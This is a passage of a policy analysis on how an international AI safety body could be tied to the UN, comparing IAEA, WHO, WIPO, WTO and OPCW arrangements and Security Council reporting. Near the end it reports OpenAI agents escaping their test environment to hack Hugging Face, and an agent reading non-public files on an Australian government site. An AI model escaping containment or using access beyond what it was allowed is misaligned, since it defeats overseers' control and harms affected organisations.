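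The figure of 89 days is misleading, though, because the IOM had existed since 1951, had been an observer in the Assembly since 1992 and had signed a looser cooperation agreement with the UN in 1996. The new agreement replaced the old one and gave each side new rights to attend the other's meetings and see its information, according to *International Organization for Migration to Join United Nations System* (2016). The IOM also had to accept being described as "non-normative", meaning that it does not set rules for states. An AI body with a mandate to write safety standards should refuse that description.

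### Exchange of letters

The WTO chose not to have a full agreement with the UN. In September 1994, the United States and the European Union appear to have argued that the future organisation was unique and had no obligation to make any arrangements with the UN (Raghavan, 1994, *US, EU Want to Keep WTO out of UN System*). By November, more than twenty delegations had spoken at an informal meeting in Geneva, and *GATT/WTO Members Want No Formal Links with UN* (Raghavan, 1994) reports that, according to one participant, none had favoured specialised agency status.

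The UN could not force the WTO's members to sign an agreement, even though the wording of Article 57 is mandatory and a trade organisation plainly has wide economic responsibilities. In December 1994 the General Assembly only noted that the Secretary-General was discussing a relationship with the head of the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The two sides exchanged their letters nine months later, and the only formal steps were the General Council's mandate and the two signatures. According to the UIA, a Brussels association that keeps a directory of international organisations, the arrangements reflect the view that there are no grounds for formal institutional links.

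The WTO kept one strong link to the UN through the International Trade Centre in Geneva, a joint subsidiary organ of the two organisations that helps developing countries to export. This status dates from GATT, according to a briefing by the International Trade Centre (2012), and the heads of the two organisations agreed in 1995 to continue it. An AI organisation that did not want the General Assembly involved in its safety tests could still share a training centre with the UN in the same way.

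### Observer status

A request for observer status can pass through the General Assembly's legal committee and the Assembly itself within one annual session. France and India requested it for the International Solar Alliance, which they had founded to spread solar power, and the Assembly granted it in the same session, in December 2021.

Observer status does not oblige the observer to report or the UN to listen, but it can be a first step towards closer attachment. The IOM was an observer for nearly 24 years before it became a related organisation.

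### What each form gives and costs

| Form | Budget | Membership | Staff and immunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary organ | Approval by the General Assembly | All UN members, through the Assembly | UN staff rules and UN immunities |
| Specialised agency | Its own, with comments from the Assembly | Its own | Usually common UN standards, with immunities under a 1947 convention |
| Related organisation | Its own, with comments if the agreement allows them | Its own | Whatever its agreements provide |
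| Exchange of letters | Its own | Its own | Its own rules, with immunities from its founding treaty |
| Observer status | Its own | Its own | Nothing from the UN |

A subsidiary organ draws its funding from a budget that 193 governments negotiate in the General Assembly. The Charter requires a two-thirds majority on budgetary questions, but in practice the Assembly tries to reach consensus, which lets a determined minority hold out for cuts. For specialised agencies, Article 17 of the Charter only allows the Assembly to examine administrative budgets and make recommendations.

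A subsidiary organ of the UN does not have to recruit members, and a government cannot leave it without leaving the UN. A specialised agency has its own membership, so it can lose members one at a time, as the World Health Organization lost the United States in January 2026. It can also start with few members, which suits an AI body intended to begin with the countries where the main developers are.

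Staff rules could cause an AI body more trouble than any other item in the table. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints UN staff according to regulations set by the Assembly, and WIPO agreed to common personnel standards partly to avoid competition for recruits. People who can test advanced models earn far more in companies than on UN salary scales. A body inside the UN would have to rely on experts lent by governments or universities, while one with a clause like the Bank's could set its own pay.

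Immunities protect an organisation from national courts, so they would matter to a body that holds confidential test results. Article 105 of the UN Charter gives them to the UN and its officials, and a subsidiary organ shares them automatically. Bodies with other forms of attachment need a treaty. A body outside the UN can get much the same protection. The WTO's founding agreement, for example, requires its members to grant immunities similar to those of the specialised agencies.

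### What the Advisory Body recommended in 2024

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) was the first thorough UN answer on whether to create an international AI agency, and it did not recommend one for the time being. The report came from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the Secretary-General convened in October 2023. The Body's members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity.

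They wrote that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement had not been made, and that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. They wanted something the UN could set up within a year, so they proposed a small AI office inside the Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General and staffed partly by people on loan from other UN bodies. It would support a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and several other schemes. Such an office has even less independence than a subsidiary organ.

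Governments adopted part of the plan. They created the panel and agreed to hold the dialogue once a year instead of twice, as proposed. In January 2025, the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which does some of what the Body wanted from an AI office, though AI is only one of its subjects.

The Body also described what might change its view: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". An agency might then write safety norms, investigate incidents, verify that states kept their obligations and monitor systems that could threaten international peace. The Body did not choose a legal form for this agency. Verification and threats to peace point towards the IAEA's form, however, because the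 Economic and Social Council is the wrong place to report on either.

The Body was cautious about comparing AI with nuclear technology. Nuclear programmes need particular materials, much of which governments control, and the weapons are expensive and hard to hide. Industry as well as states controls AI, and the Body expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. These are serious objections to copying the IAEA's inspections, but an AI agency could copy the IAEA's legal relationship with the UN without adopting its inspections.

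### Proposals for an AI agency

Most proposals for an international AI agency specify what it should do but not how it would be legally attached to the UN. The literature review *International AI institutions* groups the proposals by the institutions they take as models, and the model usually implies a legal form of attachment.

Proposals for a scientific body, such as an intergovernmental panel on AI or a Commission on Frontier AI, take the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as their model. Such a body would fit the form of a subsidiary organ, which is roughly what the UN's scientific panel on AI became. A 2023 paper by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed the Commission, as well as an Advanced AI Governance Organisation to set safety standards and help governments apply them. The natural form for the Organisation would be a specialised agency, like the bodies that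 do this work for aviation and shipping.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify governments rather than companies. It would check whether each country's regulation met international standards, and members would agree to keep out products from countries that failed. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN specialised agency, audits governments in a similar way. But the Financial Action Task Force, which applies peer pressure to countries with weak rules on money laundering, has always worked without a founding treaty.

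Proposals for an inspectorate usually refer to the IAEA. Three leaders of OpenAI wrote in May 2023 that the most powerful AI projects would probably need a similar authority that could inspect systems and require audits. Guterres supported the idea the following month and added that only member states could create such an agency. Both statements imply a related organisation able to report to the Security Council. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the building of superintelligence, drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the training of powerful models and verify compliance. Such a coalition would start outside the UN and would at first need at most an exchange of letters with it.

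China has gone further than any other government towards establishing an international AI body, as WAICO already has a founding agreement. WAICO is currently outside the UN system, so it could still take any form of attachment except that of a subsidiary organ.

### Legitimacy against deadlock

Supporters of a close tie to the UN argue that only the UN can speak for nearly every country. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them, while seven rich countries took part in all. If those seven countries ran an international AI body, they would struggle to persuade the others that its safety standards were more than a way to protect their own companies.

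A tie to the UN does less to widen participation than its supporters suggest. An evaluator with ten member countries would still have ten after signing an agreement with the UN. Other countries would gain the useful right to read its reports and question its director, but they would not gain a vote. A subsidiary organ does give every UN member a vote, but many may not use it. When the General Assembly approved the members of the AI panel over American opposition, 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote at all.

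The value of universal legitimacy depends on what the body does. Writing standards or collecting incident reports requires many governments to cooperate, and UN affiliation makes it easier for them to do so. A body that tests unreleased models needs the consent of a few companies and two or three governments, which UN affiliation could make harder to get.

Opponents of a close tie say that the UN is slow and that any large power can paralyse it. The dates only partly support the first complaint. The Bank, the IAEA and the IOM each had an agreement within ten months of starting formal talks, which is less time than the AI panel took to get its rules. This sample makes the UN look faster than it is, because it includes only organisations that wanted an agreement and got one, but it suggests that founding the organisation is the slow step. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December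 1953, and the IAEA's Statute entered into force in July 1957. Its agreement with the UN followed less than four months later.

The risk of deadlock depends on the body's legal form. It is greatest for a subsidiary organ, which has to return to the General Assembly for its budget and for any change in its mandate, although no country has a veto there. An agency's own board takes its daily decisions once its agreement with the UN is in force. The Security Council could deadlock over an AI crisis whether or not the agency had a tie to the UN.

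The Advisory Body warned that AI systems are so fast and opaque that waiting for a threat to emerge before responding may be too late. In 2024 it nevertheless advised keeping watch and leaving the decision on an agency to member states. If an agency takes as long to found as the IAEA did, governments that start negotiating when the first uncontrollable system appears will not have the agency until about three and a half years later. They could shorten this by drafting a statute in advance. The IAEA's founders saved time in a similar way by setting up a preparatory commission, which had settled almost all of the agreement with the UN before the Statute was in force.

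## What a relationship agreement obliges each side to do

The agreement that the IAEA's preparatory commission negotiated with the UN in 1957 has 24 articles, many of which deal with pensions, statistics and travel documents. The articles that matter to an AI body set out who must send what to whom and what the recipient must then do with it. They usually require little of the recipient.

Neither organisation has much of a remedy if the other breaks a promise. The agreement contains no procedure for settling disputes between them. Article X lets the IAEA seek advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice, but not on its relations with the UN. The IAEA could therefore ask the Court about a point of nuclear law, but not whether the Secretary-General had wrongly failed to answer one of its letters. In practice, compliance depends on the two secretariats carrying out their duties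 as routine and on the embarrassment a refusal would cause.

### Recognition, reports and resolutions

In Article I of its relationship agreement with the IAEA, the UN recognises the agency as responsible for international work on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, "under the aegis of the United Nations as specified in this Agreement". The closing words limit the UN's aegis, or sponsorship and protection, to what the other articles provide, so it does not give the UN a general power of supervision. The same article calls the IAEA autonomous. In return, the agency accepts the UN's responsibility for peace, security and development and agrees to act in line with the UN's disarmament policies.

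The UN recognises the IAEA but keeps its own rights in the field, so the agency has no monopoly. The UN's Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation is older than the agency and still reports to the General Assembly. An AI agency would probably have to work alongside the UN's scientific panel on AI in the same way.

Article III requires the IAEA to report on its activities to the General Assembly at each regular session, and to the Economic and Social Council and other organs on matters in their fields. It also provides for reports to the Security Council. The Assembly normally debates the annual report, but the agreement does not oblige it to, and the Assembly cannot dictate what the report contains. The agency's member governments have more influence over the text, because under the Statute the Board of Governors prepares the reports that the agency must make to the UN, and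 the General Conference approves most of them or sends them back. If an AI body copied this procedure, a government could try to soften a passage about one of its companies before the report reached the UN.

The UN's reporting duty is weaker than the agency's. Article IV requires the Secretary-General to report to the UN "as appropriate" on joint activities with the agency, and to send the agency a copy.

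Under Article V, the UN sends the IAEA any resolution that concerns it, along with the records of the debate, and the agency must consider it. If the UN asks, the agency must also report what it or its member states have done as a result, within the limits of its Statute. The agency can therefore comply with Article V by considering a resolution, taking no action and reporting this if asked. The Security Council has more power under the Charter, which requires UN members to carry out its decisions in the agencies they belong to as well.

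### Documents, seats and agendas

Article VI requires the "fullest and promptest" exchange of appropriate information and documents. The agency must also provide special studies when the UN requests them, as far as its Statute allows and "to the extent practicable", and the UN must do the same for the agency. Each side judges for itself what is appropriate or practicable. If the General Assembly asked an AI body how well current models can write malicious code, the body could send a review of published research instead of running new tests, and the UN would struggle to call this a breach.

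Article VII deals with attendance:

- The Secretary-General may attend the General Conference and the Board of Governors, and may speak but not vote on matters of common interest.
- The Director General may attend the General Assembly's plenary meetings for consultation, and may take part without a vote in its committees and in the Economic and Social Council. The Security Council has to invite him.
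- Each of them may send any person as a representative.

The article's last paragraph gets less attention but may be more useful to a small organisation. If the IAEA presents a written statement for distribution, the UN secretariat must circulate it to every member of the appropriate organ, and the IAEA must do the same for UN statements. A government that disliked a warning would have no right under this clause to stop it from reaching the others, though no government would have to answer it.

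Under Article VIII, either organisation can propose agenda items to the other. The Director General must put the UN's items on the provisional agenda of the General Conference, the Board or another suitable organ. The Secretary-General passes the agency's items on to UN organs "in accordance with his authority". The governments in each organ still adopt their own agenda and can leave an item out, so the article does not guarantee that a proposal will be discussed.

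### Money, other partners and amendments

Article XVI requires the agency to send its annual budget to the UN, and the General Assembly may make recommendations on the budget's "administrative aspects". That phrase covers matters such as staff costs and office services much more clearly than the number of inspections. The agency can reject the recommendations, and the Assembly cannot cut the budget. The agreement gives the agency no claim on the UN's money.

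Under Article XX, the agency must tell the UN about the nature and scope of a formal agreement before concluding it, and again afterwards. This applies to agreements with specialised agencies, other intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations with consultative status at the UN. The UN gets time to object, but it has no veto and the agency does not have to wait for an answer.

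Under Article XXII, the Secretary-General and the Director General may agree on how to implement the agreement in the light of experience, without going back to the General Conference or the General Assembly. This is quicker than an amendment under Article XXIII, which both bodies must pass, but it cannot change the articles themselves.

### An annual report's route to the Assembly

The IAEA's report on 2024 was still before the General Assembly in November 2025. On 29 October, Australia's ambassador to the UN, James Larsen, had introduced the draft resolution on the report because Australia chaired the Board of Governors. In *Introduction to the United Nations General Assembly of Draft Resolution A/80/L.7*, Larsen (2025) described the resolution as the "formal instrument" through which the Assembly considers the agency's work. He cited the Statute and the 1957 agreement as its basis, although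 neither requires the Assembly to adopt a resolution.

Diplomats in Vienna had prepared the draft by updating the previous year's text, and they had unanimously endorsed its submission. But the notes Larsen read out suggest that states still disagreed considerably. One state repeated a reservation it had first made about the report covering 2022. Some states pointed out that four of the General Conference's resolutions had gone to a vote. The conference's president had also declared that three resolutions from the previous year remained valid, probably because members could not agree on new ones.

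According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Overwhelmingly Adopts Resolution*, Rafael Grossi, Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Assembly that the agency had carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 and had drawn conclusions about nuclear material in 175 states. He also said that it had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran in June 2025, after attacks on the country's nuclear sites, and that full inspections had not resumed.

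Ukraine's representative then condemned Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant and proposed that the IAEA take temporary charge of it. Because this was a proposal in a speech, it created no duty under Article V, which applies only to resolutions. Even if the Assembly had adopted the idea, the agency would only have had to consider it.

The Assembly postponed its decision on the draft and returned to it on 14 November, 68 years to the day after the agreement entered into force. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2025), prepared for that meeting, welcomed the chance to "join consensus", but there was no consensus. The New Region's *UN resolution lauding IAEA draws sharp criticism from Iran* (2025) reports 146 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Russia) and one abstention (Iran). The other 44 UN members did not vote. The unanimous endorsement in Vienna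 had covered only the submission of the draft, so it did not commit any state to vote for it in New York.

The vote on the IAEA's resolution was probably less of a crisis than it looks. *Swiss voting record in the 80th UN General Assembly*, published by Switzerland's foreign ministry, the FDFA, lists forty consecutive resolutions that the Assembly put to recorded votes at a single meeting on 15 December 2025. Most concerned development. One on sustainable mountain development passed by 178 votes to 1, and one on consumer product safety by 179 to 3, so opposing a routine text was not unusual that autumn. The IAEA's resolution received fewer votes in favour than these two, mainly because fewer states took part. Even if it had been defeated, the agreement would not have changed, and the agency would still have owed the Assembly a report the following year.

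In September 2026 the IAEA's General Conference adopted none of its five traditional resolutions, RIA Novosti reported, citing Russia's mission in Vienna. The conference's president said he understood that the agency would keep working under the earlier versions, and that Grossi would keep reporting on them, until members agreed on new ones.

The annual report reached New York anyway. Kuwait, the new chair of the Board, introduced the resolution on 23 October 2026 with 111 co-sponsors, more than half of the UN's members. Kuwait News' *Kuwait presents UN draft resolution with historic sponsorship of 111 states* quotes Grossi as calling this a historic record. Like Australia a year earlier, Kuwait hoped the Assembly would adopt the text without a vote.

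The debate can be hostile even when there are many sponsors. Iran's representative, Gholamhossein Darzi, complained that the General Conference, the Board and Grossi had all failed to condemn the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, according to Mehr News Agency's *Tehran's call for impartiality to the IAEA*. China called on the agency to protect access to peaceful nuclear technology and to support diplomacy, according to *China calls on IAEA to back peaceful nuclear cooperation, diplomacy on Iran* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. The agreement entitles governments to a report, and they can use the debate on it to criticise the agency for almost anything. An AI body's director should expect similar criticism every autumn.

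### What is standard and what was bargained for

The World Health Organization (WHO) approved its agreement with the UN in July 1948, and the text appears in the same collection as the *Agreement between the World Health Organization and the Pan American Health Organization*. Comparing WHO's UN agreement with the IAEA's and with WIPO's 1974 agreement helps to show which wording is standard and which was negotiated.

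| Subject | WHO, 1948 | IAEA, 1957 | WIPO, 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Responsible for action under its own constitution | Responsible for peaceful uses, under the UN's aegis | Responsible for its field, subject to the competence of other UN bodies |
| Its agenda proposals | The Economic and Social Council must put them on its agenda | The Secretary-General brings them to the right organ, including the General Assembly and the Security Council | The Economic and Social Council must put them on its provisional agenda |
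| UN recommendations or resolutions | Submission to a governing organ, with a report in due course | Consideration, with a report on request | As for WHO |
| The Assembly's comments on the budget | Any item | Administrative aspects | Whatever it thinks desirable |

All three agreements provide for attendance without a vote and require notice of agreements with other organisations. The stock phrase "fullest and promptest" exchange of documents appeared in WHO's agreement nine years before the IAEA's. WHO also included the notice requirement in its agreements with the International Labour Organisation and the UN's food and agriculture agency. In each, both sides promised to inform the Economic and Social Council "forthwith" of the terms and to send the text to the Secretary-General for recording once it took effect.

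The budget clauses differ much more. WHO agreed to consult the UN about including its whole budget in a general UN budget, and accepted that the UN might one day collect its members' contributions. A common budget never came about. The IAEA's negotiators obtained a narrower clause that limits the Assembly's comments to administration, which suits an agency whose main work is politically sensitive.

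WHO's relationship agreement lets it place items before the Economic and Social Council, subject to consultation, but the clause does not cover the General Assembly or the Security Council. The IAEA can approach both, but only through the Secretary-General and with no guarantee that its item will reach the agenda. An AI body that expects to raise alarms should prefer the IAEA's wider access, even though it is less certain.

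WIPO's recognition clause requires it to respect the responsibilities of UNESCO and three UN bodies concerned with trade, development and industry. Article 10 also requires WIPO to help transfer technology to developing countries. These provisions probably reflect the politics of 1974, when developing countries used their majority in the General Assembly to call for a new international economic order. An AI body would very likely face similar demands. Countries with little computing power could make their approval depend on a clause about training or access to models.

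### Clauses to copy and clauses to rewrite

An AI body could copy the articles on attendance, agenda items and amendment almost word for word, since they concern only the two organisations. Article VII, which allows the Director General to send "any person" to represent the agency, would need one addition to exclude employees of the companies whose systems the AI body tests.

The implementing clause, Article XXII, could matter more for AI than it has for nuclear energy. The heads of the two organisations could use it to agree on the format of incident reports or a list of contacts, and revise them each year as the technology changed. If the negotiators put such details in the articles instead, any correction would need a General Assembly vote.

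Reporting once a year is probably too slow. The Assembly debated the IAEA's report on 2024 ten months after that year had ended. After a similar delay, AI companies may well have replaced the models described in an AI body's report. An AI body could keep the annual report for the public debate and promise shorter updates in between. It should also allow its director to send the report if the member states have not approved it by a fixed date. A divided conference could easily delay approval, as the failure to adopt resolutions in Vienna in 2026 shows.

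Four of the clauses are harder to adapt and need new wording because an AI evaluator and the IAEA get their information from different sources. The IAEA learns much of what it knows about a country's nuclear material from that country's government, which has accepted safeguards by treaty, while an AI evaluator depends on companies that let it test their models under contract.

Under Article VI the body promises special studies, but the promise would mean little if each company could forbid it to pass on the results. The agreement should therefore require the body to secure permission in its contracts, for example the right to give the UN a summary of any dangerous abilities it finds, without the test questions or the model itself. Article II, the confidentiality clause, would still protect the rest. Testing is also expensive, and WHO's agreement has a provision worth borrowing, under which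 the two sides consult on a fair way to share the cost if a UN request causes substantial extra expense.

Article V covers action by the agency and its member states. If an AI body had the same clause and the General Assembly asked developers to report serious incidents, the body would have to report only on its own response and that of governments. The clause should also cover what developers have done, as far as the body knows. The body still could not force a company to explain itself, but the Assembly would at least learn which companies had responded.

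Article XX has the largest gap, because it does not cover agreements with companies. If WAICO accepted the clause as it stands, it would have to notify the UN of a formal agreement with the OECD but not of a contract with a leading Chinese developer. An AI body's version should cover every agreement with a developer and require the body to disclose the models covered, any payments and the limits on publication. Advance notice could delay a test that has to take place before a model's release, so it would be sensible to require it only for general agreements with a company and to allow notice of individual tests up to a few weeks afterwards.

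The budget clause needs a similar extension. The General Assembly's right to comment on administration does not clearly cover the sources of an agency's income, which matter a good deal if an evaluator is partly funded by fees or gifts from the companies it evaluates. The body should send the UN a list of its income by donor and customer along with its budget. The Assembly could then publicly question a large payment from a developer, though it could not make the body return the money.

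## Reports to the Security Council and confidential information

If the IAEA concludes that a government has broken its nuclear obligations, it follows a separate procedure that leads to the Security Council instead of waiting for its annual report to the General Assembly. An AI body would need a similar procedure if it expected to find anything urgent.

### From the inspectors to the Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the government to remedy it and reports the case to the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Article III.2 of the agency's agreement with the United Nations repeats the duty to inform the Council and the Assembly. If the government does not remedy the non-compliance, the Board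 may also suspend the agency's assistance to it (Fisher, 2023).

In practice the Board has a good deal of discretion, although the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* says the process is automatic in theory because the Statute uses the word "shall" for each step. The Arms Control Association also points out that the Statute neither defines non-compliance nor gives criteria for finding it. The Board's 35 member governments decide by majority vote, and *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* notes that the Board can take the last steps one after another or all at once. In 2004 the Board learned that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium. It expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance and sent no report to the Council.

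The agreement also provides a quicker path that does not require the Board to vote first. Article III.1(b) requires the agency to notify the Council whenever its work raises questions within the Council's competence, even if no government has broken a rule. On 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked Iran, the Director General reported the military operation to both the Board and the Council, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

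### Two findings against Iran

The Board has found Iran in non-compliance twice, twenty years apart. The votes in the table are in favour, against and abstaining.

| Step | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Board finds non-compliance | 24 September 2005 (22–1–12) | 12 June 2025 (19–3–11) |
| Board decides to report to the Council | 4 February 2006 (27–3–5), 133 days later | 9 September 2026 (23–3–8), 454 days later |
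| UN sanctions start or return | 23 December 2006, 322 days after the report | 27 September 2025, 107 days after the finding and 347 days before the report |

In Iran's case, the longest delay came before the Board found non-compliance. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant in August 2002, and the Director General told the Board in June 2003 that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. The Board waited another 27 months to make its finding, largely because France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Tehran. After the Board reported the case to the Council, the Council issued a statement in March 2006, demanded in July that Iran stop enrichment, and imposed sanctions in December, about three and a half years after the Director General's 2003 report. The agency did not give its final assessment of possible military work until December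 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

In the second case, the sanctions came from a procedure under the 2015 nuclear deal, not from the Board's finding. The Council had lifted its earlier resolutions on Iran on the condition that they would return thirty days after a participant in the deal complained of serious non-performance, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained on 28 August 2025, and a draft resolution to keep the relief won only four votes. Kitsell (2025), in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, told the Board that six resolutions were back in force. Iran, Russia and China reject the legality of the procedure.

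The Security Council almost certainly knew of the problem before the Board reported Iran in September 2026. Gauquelin and Zappei (2026), in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, describe the vote as the first such referral in 20 years and as diplomatic pressure. That same week the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in a war that had lasted more than six months, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), the agency could no longer verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which it had estimated at 440.9 kilograms before the attacks of June 2025. Iran's foreign ministry argued that those attacks, not any breach by Iran, had kept the inspectors out.

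How Russia and China voted explains more of the difference between 2006 and 2026 than the procedure does. Both supported the report in February 2006, and the Council adopted sanctions unanimously that December. In 2026 both voted against the report, and IntelliNews notes that they could veto any further measures. An AI body could shorten the early steps by setting deadlines for its board, but it could not make the permanent members agree.

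An agency can also lose access by reporting. Within days of the February 2006 vote, Iran stopped applying an additional protocol that had given inspectors wider rights. An AI evaluator would face a greater risk of losing access, because companies usually grant it voluntarily.

### Which secrets the Council can ask for

Under Article II of the UN–IAEA agreement, neither organisation has to hand over material if it judges that doing so would betray the confidence of a member or of "anyone from whom it shall have received such information", a phrase broad enough to cover companies. The IAEA can therefore refuse the General Assembly or the Secretary-General a document that a government gave it in confidence.

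The protection is "subject to the provisions of Article IX", which requires the agency to give the Security Council, on request, the information and assistance the Council needs to maintain or restore peace. The agency cannot refuse such a request because of confidentiality. It could still argue that the Council does not need a particular detail, because Article IX covers only information that "may be required" for the Council's work.

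The Council has to request the information first. A permanent member could probably veto the request, although governments might dispute whether it is a procedural matter, which is not subject to veto. A veto power would protect some AI companies better than others. The United States and China could block requests about their own developers, but Canada and South Korea could not.

Documents can also leak without any request. The IAEA marks its reports on Iran "For official use only", yet journalists often describe them on the day of issue, and the website Iran Watch publishes copies. A report that goes to 35 governments is unlikely to stay secret for long. An AI body should assume the same of its own reports and leave out anything that would help an attacker.

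### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the convention that bans these weapons. The convention requires its 41-member Executive Council to bring cases of "particular gravity and urgency" directly to the attention of the General Assembly and the Security Council. Under the OPCW's relationship agreement with the UN, signed in October 2000, these cases go through the Secretary-General. The Executive Council can act without waiting for the yearly conference of all members, but decisions on matters of substance need two-thirds of its whole membership, or 28 votes, whereas 23 votes were more than enough at the IAEA in 2026.

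The OPCW also has a simpler question to answer than the IAEA. The convention bans any use of chemical weapons, so once laboratories confirm the chemical, the seriousness of an attack is rarely in doubt and the dispute is about who carried it out.

In 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in Syria that could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint OPCW–UN investigation to identify those responsible. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for mustard gas attacks. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on those findings. On 24 October Russia vetoed a renewal of the mandate, two days before the investigators held the government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed two more drafts on 16 and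 17 November, and the investigation ended.

The OPCW's members then created a replacement within their own organisation. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify perpetrators in Syria, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the decision. An AI body should therefore have its own investigators from the start, with a mandate and budget from its members. It can still lend them to the Council, but the Council should not be able to end their work.

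### What the Council has heard about AI

The Council first met formally on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. China did not want AI to become a "runaway horse", and the United States was concerned about its use for censorship and repression, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The United States convened a second formal meeting in December 2024. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* also lists informal sessions on disinformation and on trustworthy AI. South Korea held an open debate in September 2025, and four Council members issued a joint statement on AI and peace at the end of that year, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

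The meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency that month, invited four speakers:

- Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI
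- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI
- Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic
- Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that OpenAI's agents had hacked in July after escaping their test environment

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue each proposed parts of a reporting system. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman called for fast, accurate classification of incidents and secure channels for sharing threats. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security, along with common tests for misuse and loss of control. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents did.

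The governments disagreed much more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed "a global regulatory scheme" and wanted the Council to share good practice, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Xinhua reported in Chinese that Russia's representative said states should decide at the national level how to keep AI under human control. France wanted countries to write rules together within the UN.

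None of the speakers needed a relationship agreement to address the Council, because its rules of procedure allow it to invite anyone it considers competent. France used this rule to invite a panel co-chair who has no channel of his own. But the presidency changes every month, and a less interested government could have chosen another subject, so an AI body with only this route would have to wait for a sympathetic president.

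Latvia held the presidency in November 2026 and kept AI on the agenda. With Greece, it also set up an informal expert group on emerging threats, due to meet for the first time that month, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. Latvia's ambassador said the Council did not intend to write global AI rules, which she described as a task for the General Assembly. The group could still be a useful place for an AI body to explain a technical finding before diplomats had to make a decision. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* identifies the lack of regular access to technical expertise as one of the Council's main gaps.

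### What an AI body could report

No treaty yet limits how governments or companies may develop powerful AI models, so nobody can be in non-compliance in the IAEA's sense. If states negotiated one, it could make several kinds of conduct reportable, such as refusing evaluators access, hiding a serious incident or continuing to run a system after it fails an agreed safety test. Amodei's proposal for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be the easiest to connect to existing law, since the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already lets any party complain to the Security Council about a suspected breach.

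A government can misuse a right to complain to the Security Council. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention and asked the Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour, with three members against and ten abstaining. The convention has no inspectorate that could have tested the accusation. An AI treaty should require its evaluators to report first, as IAEA inspectors do, so that a government's accusation alone cannot start a case.

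Companies build most advanced AI systems, while the Council mostly deals with states. The Center on International Cooperation argues that the Council was designed for identifiable actors and conduct traceable to them, and that AI often provides neither. In the Hugging Face case, the agents belonged to a known company, but the company had not ordered the attack. The treaty should therefore make each government responsible for supervising its developers. The board could then find that a government had failed to investigate an incident or had concealed one, without proving that it intended harm.

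Governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before it is reported to the Security Council. The IAEA has a rough measure for nuclear material. It counts about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent as enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran's 440.9 kilograms would have been enough for about ten. AI has no equivalent measure. The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computing used to train a model as one sign of risk, but a small model with the right tools can be more dangerous than a large one without them.

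It would be hard to draw a line between AI incidents that threaten international peace and those that don't. The Indian Express reports that on the day of the September meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June and read non-public files. Few diplomats would call that a threat to international peace. An agent that shut down hospitals in three countries might well be one, and many possible cases would fall in between. In The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, a European diplomat raised a more extreme case, asking whether interacting algorithms could one day trigger a war.

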